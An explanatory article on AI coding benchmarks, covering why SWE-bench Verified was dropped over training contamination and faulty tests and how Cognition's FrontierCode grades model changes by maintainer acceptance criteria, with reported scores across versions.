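Even a test made from real work can lose its value. In SWE-bench Verified, models must fix real bugs in public software projects, and automatic tests check each repair. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped using the benchmark because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests it examined rejected correct repairs. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* cites this as a case where scores can level off because of flaws in the test rather than limits in the models.

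Leaked solutions could raise a model's score without making it a better programmer, while faulty tests could keep a capable model from getting full marks. Some tests accepted only one way of making a repair, and others checked for changes that the instructions had not requested.

Cognition's benchmark FrontierCode, described in *Introducing FrontierCode*, applies a stricter standard. It tests whether the people who maintain a software project would accept a model's changes into it. A repair can work and still be unacceptable if, for example, it duplicates existing code or its tests would not catch future faults. The maintainers write the tasks and the grading criteria. A solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero, and the others receive a weighted score.

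Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes the second version, which has larger tasks and 43 per cent more essential criteria. Eight models that had scored between 44 and 55 per cent on version 1.1 scored between 18 and 46 per cent on the new version. Claude Opus 5.5 was first in October, with 45.5 per cent. The next month, Anthropic reported 49.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. These are average scores, so they don't show what share of the changes a maintainer would have accepted.

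Cognition has a commercial interest in the results because it ranks its own models alongside its competitors'. In the new version, however, its SWE-2 model fell from third to sixth among the eight models.

Deciding what a model should have known to do is harder. FrontierCode gives credit for thoroughness, such as finding the same fault in a second place that the instructions don't mention. This resembles the wide tests that counted against SWE-bench Verified, but FrontierCode's maintainers try to include only requirements that a good programmer could infer from the instructions and the existing code. Experts therefore have to judge whether a requirement is fair, which takes a lot of time. More than 20 developers worked on the benchmark, and each spent over 40 hours on every task they wrote.
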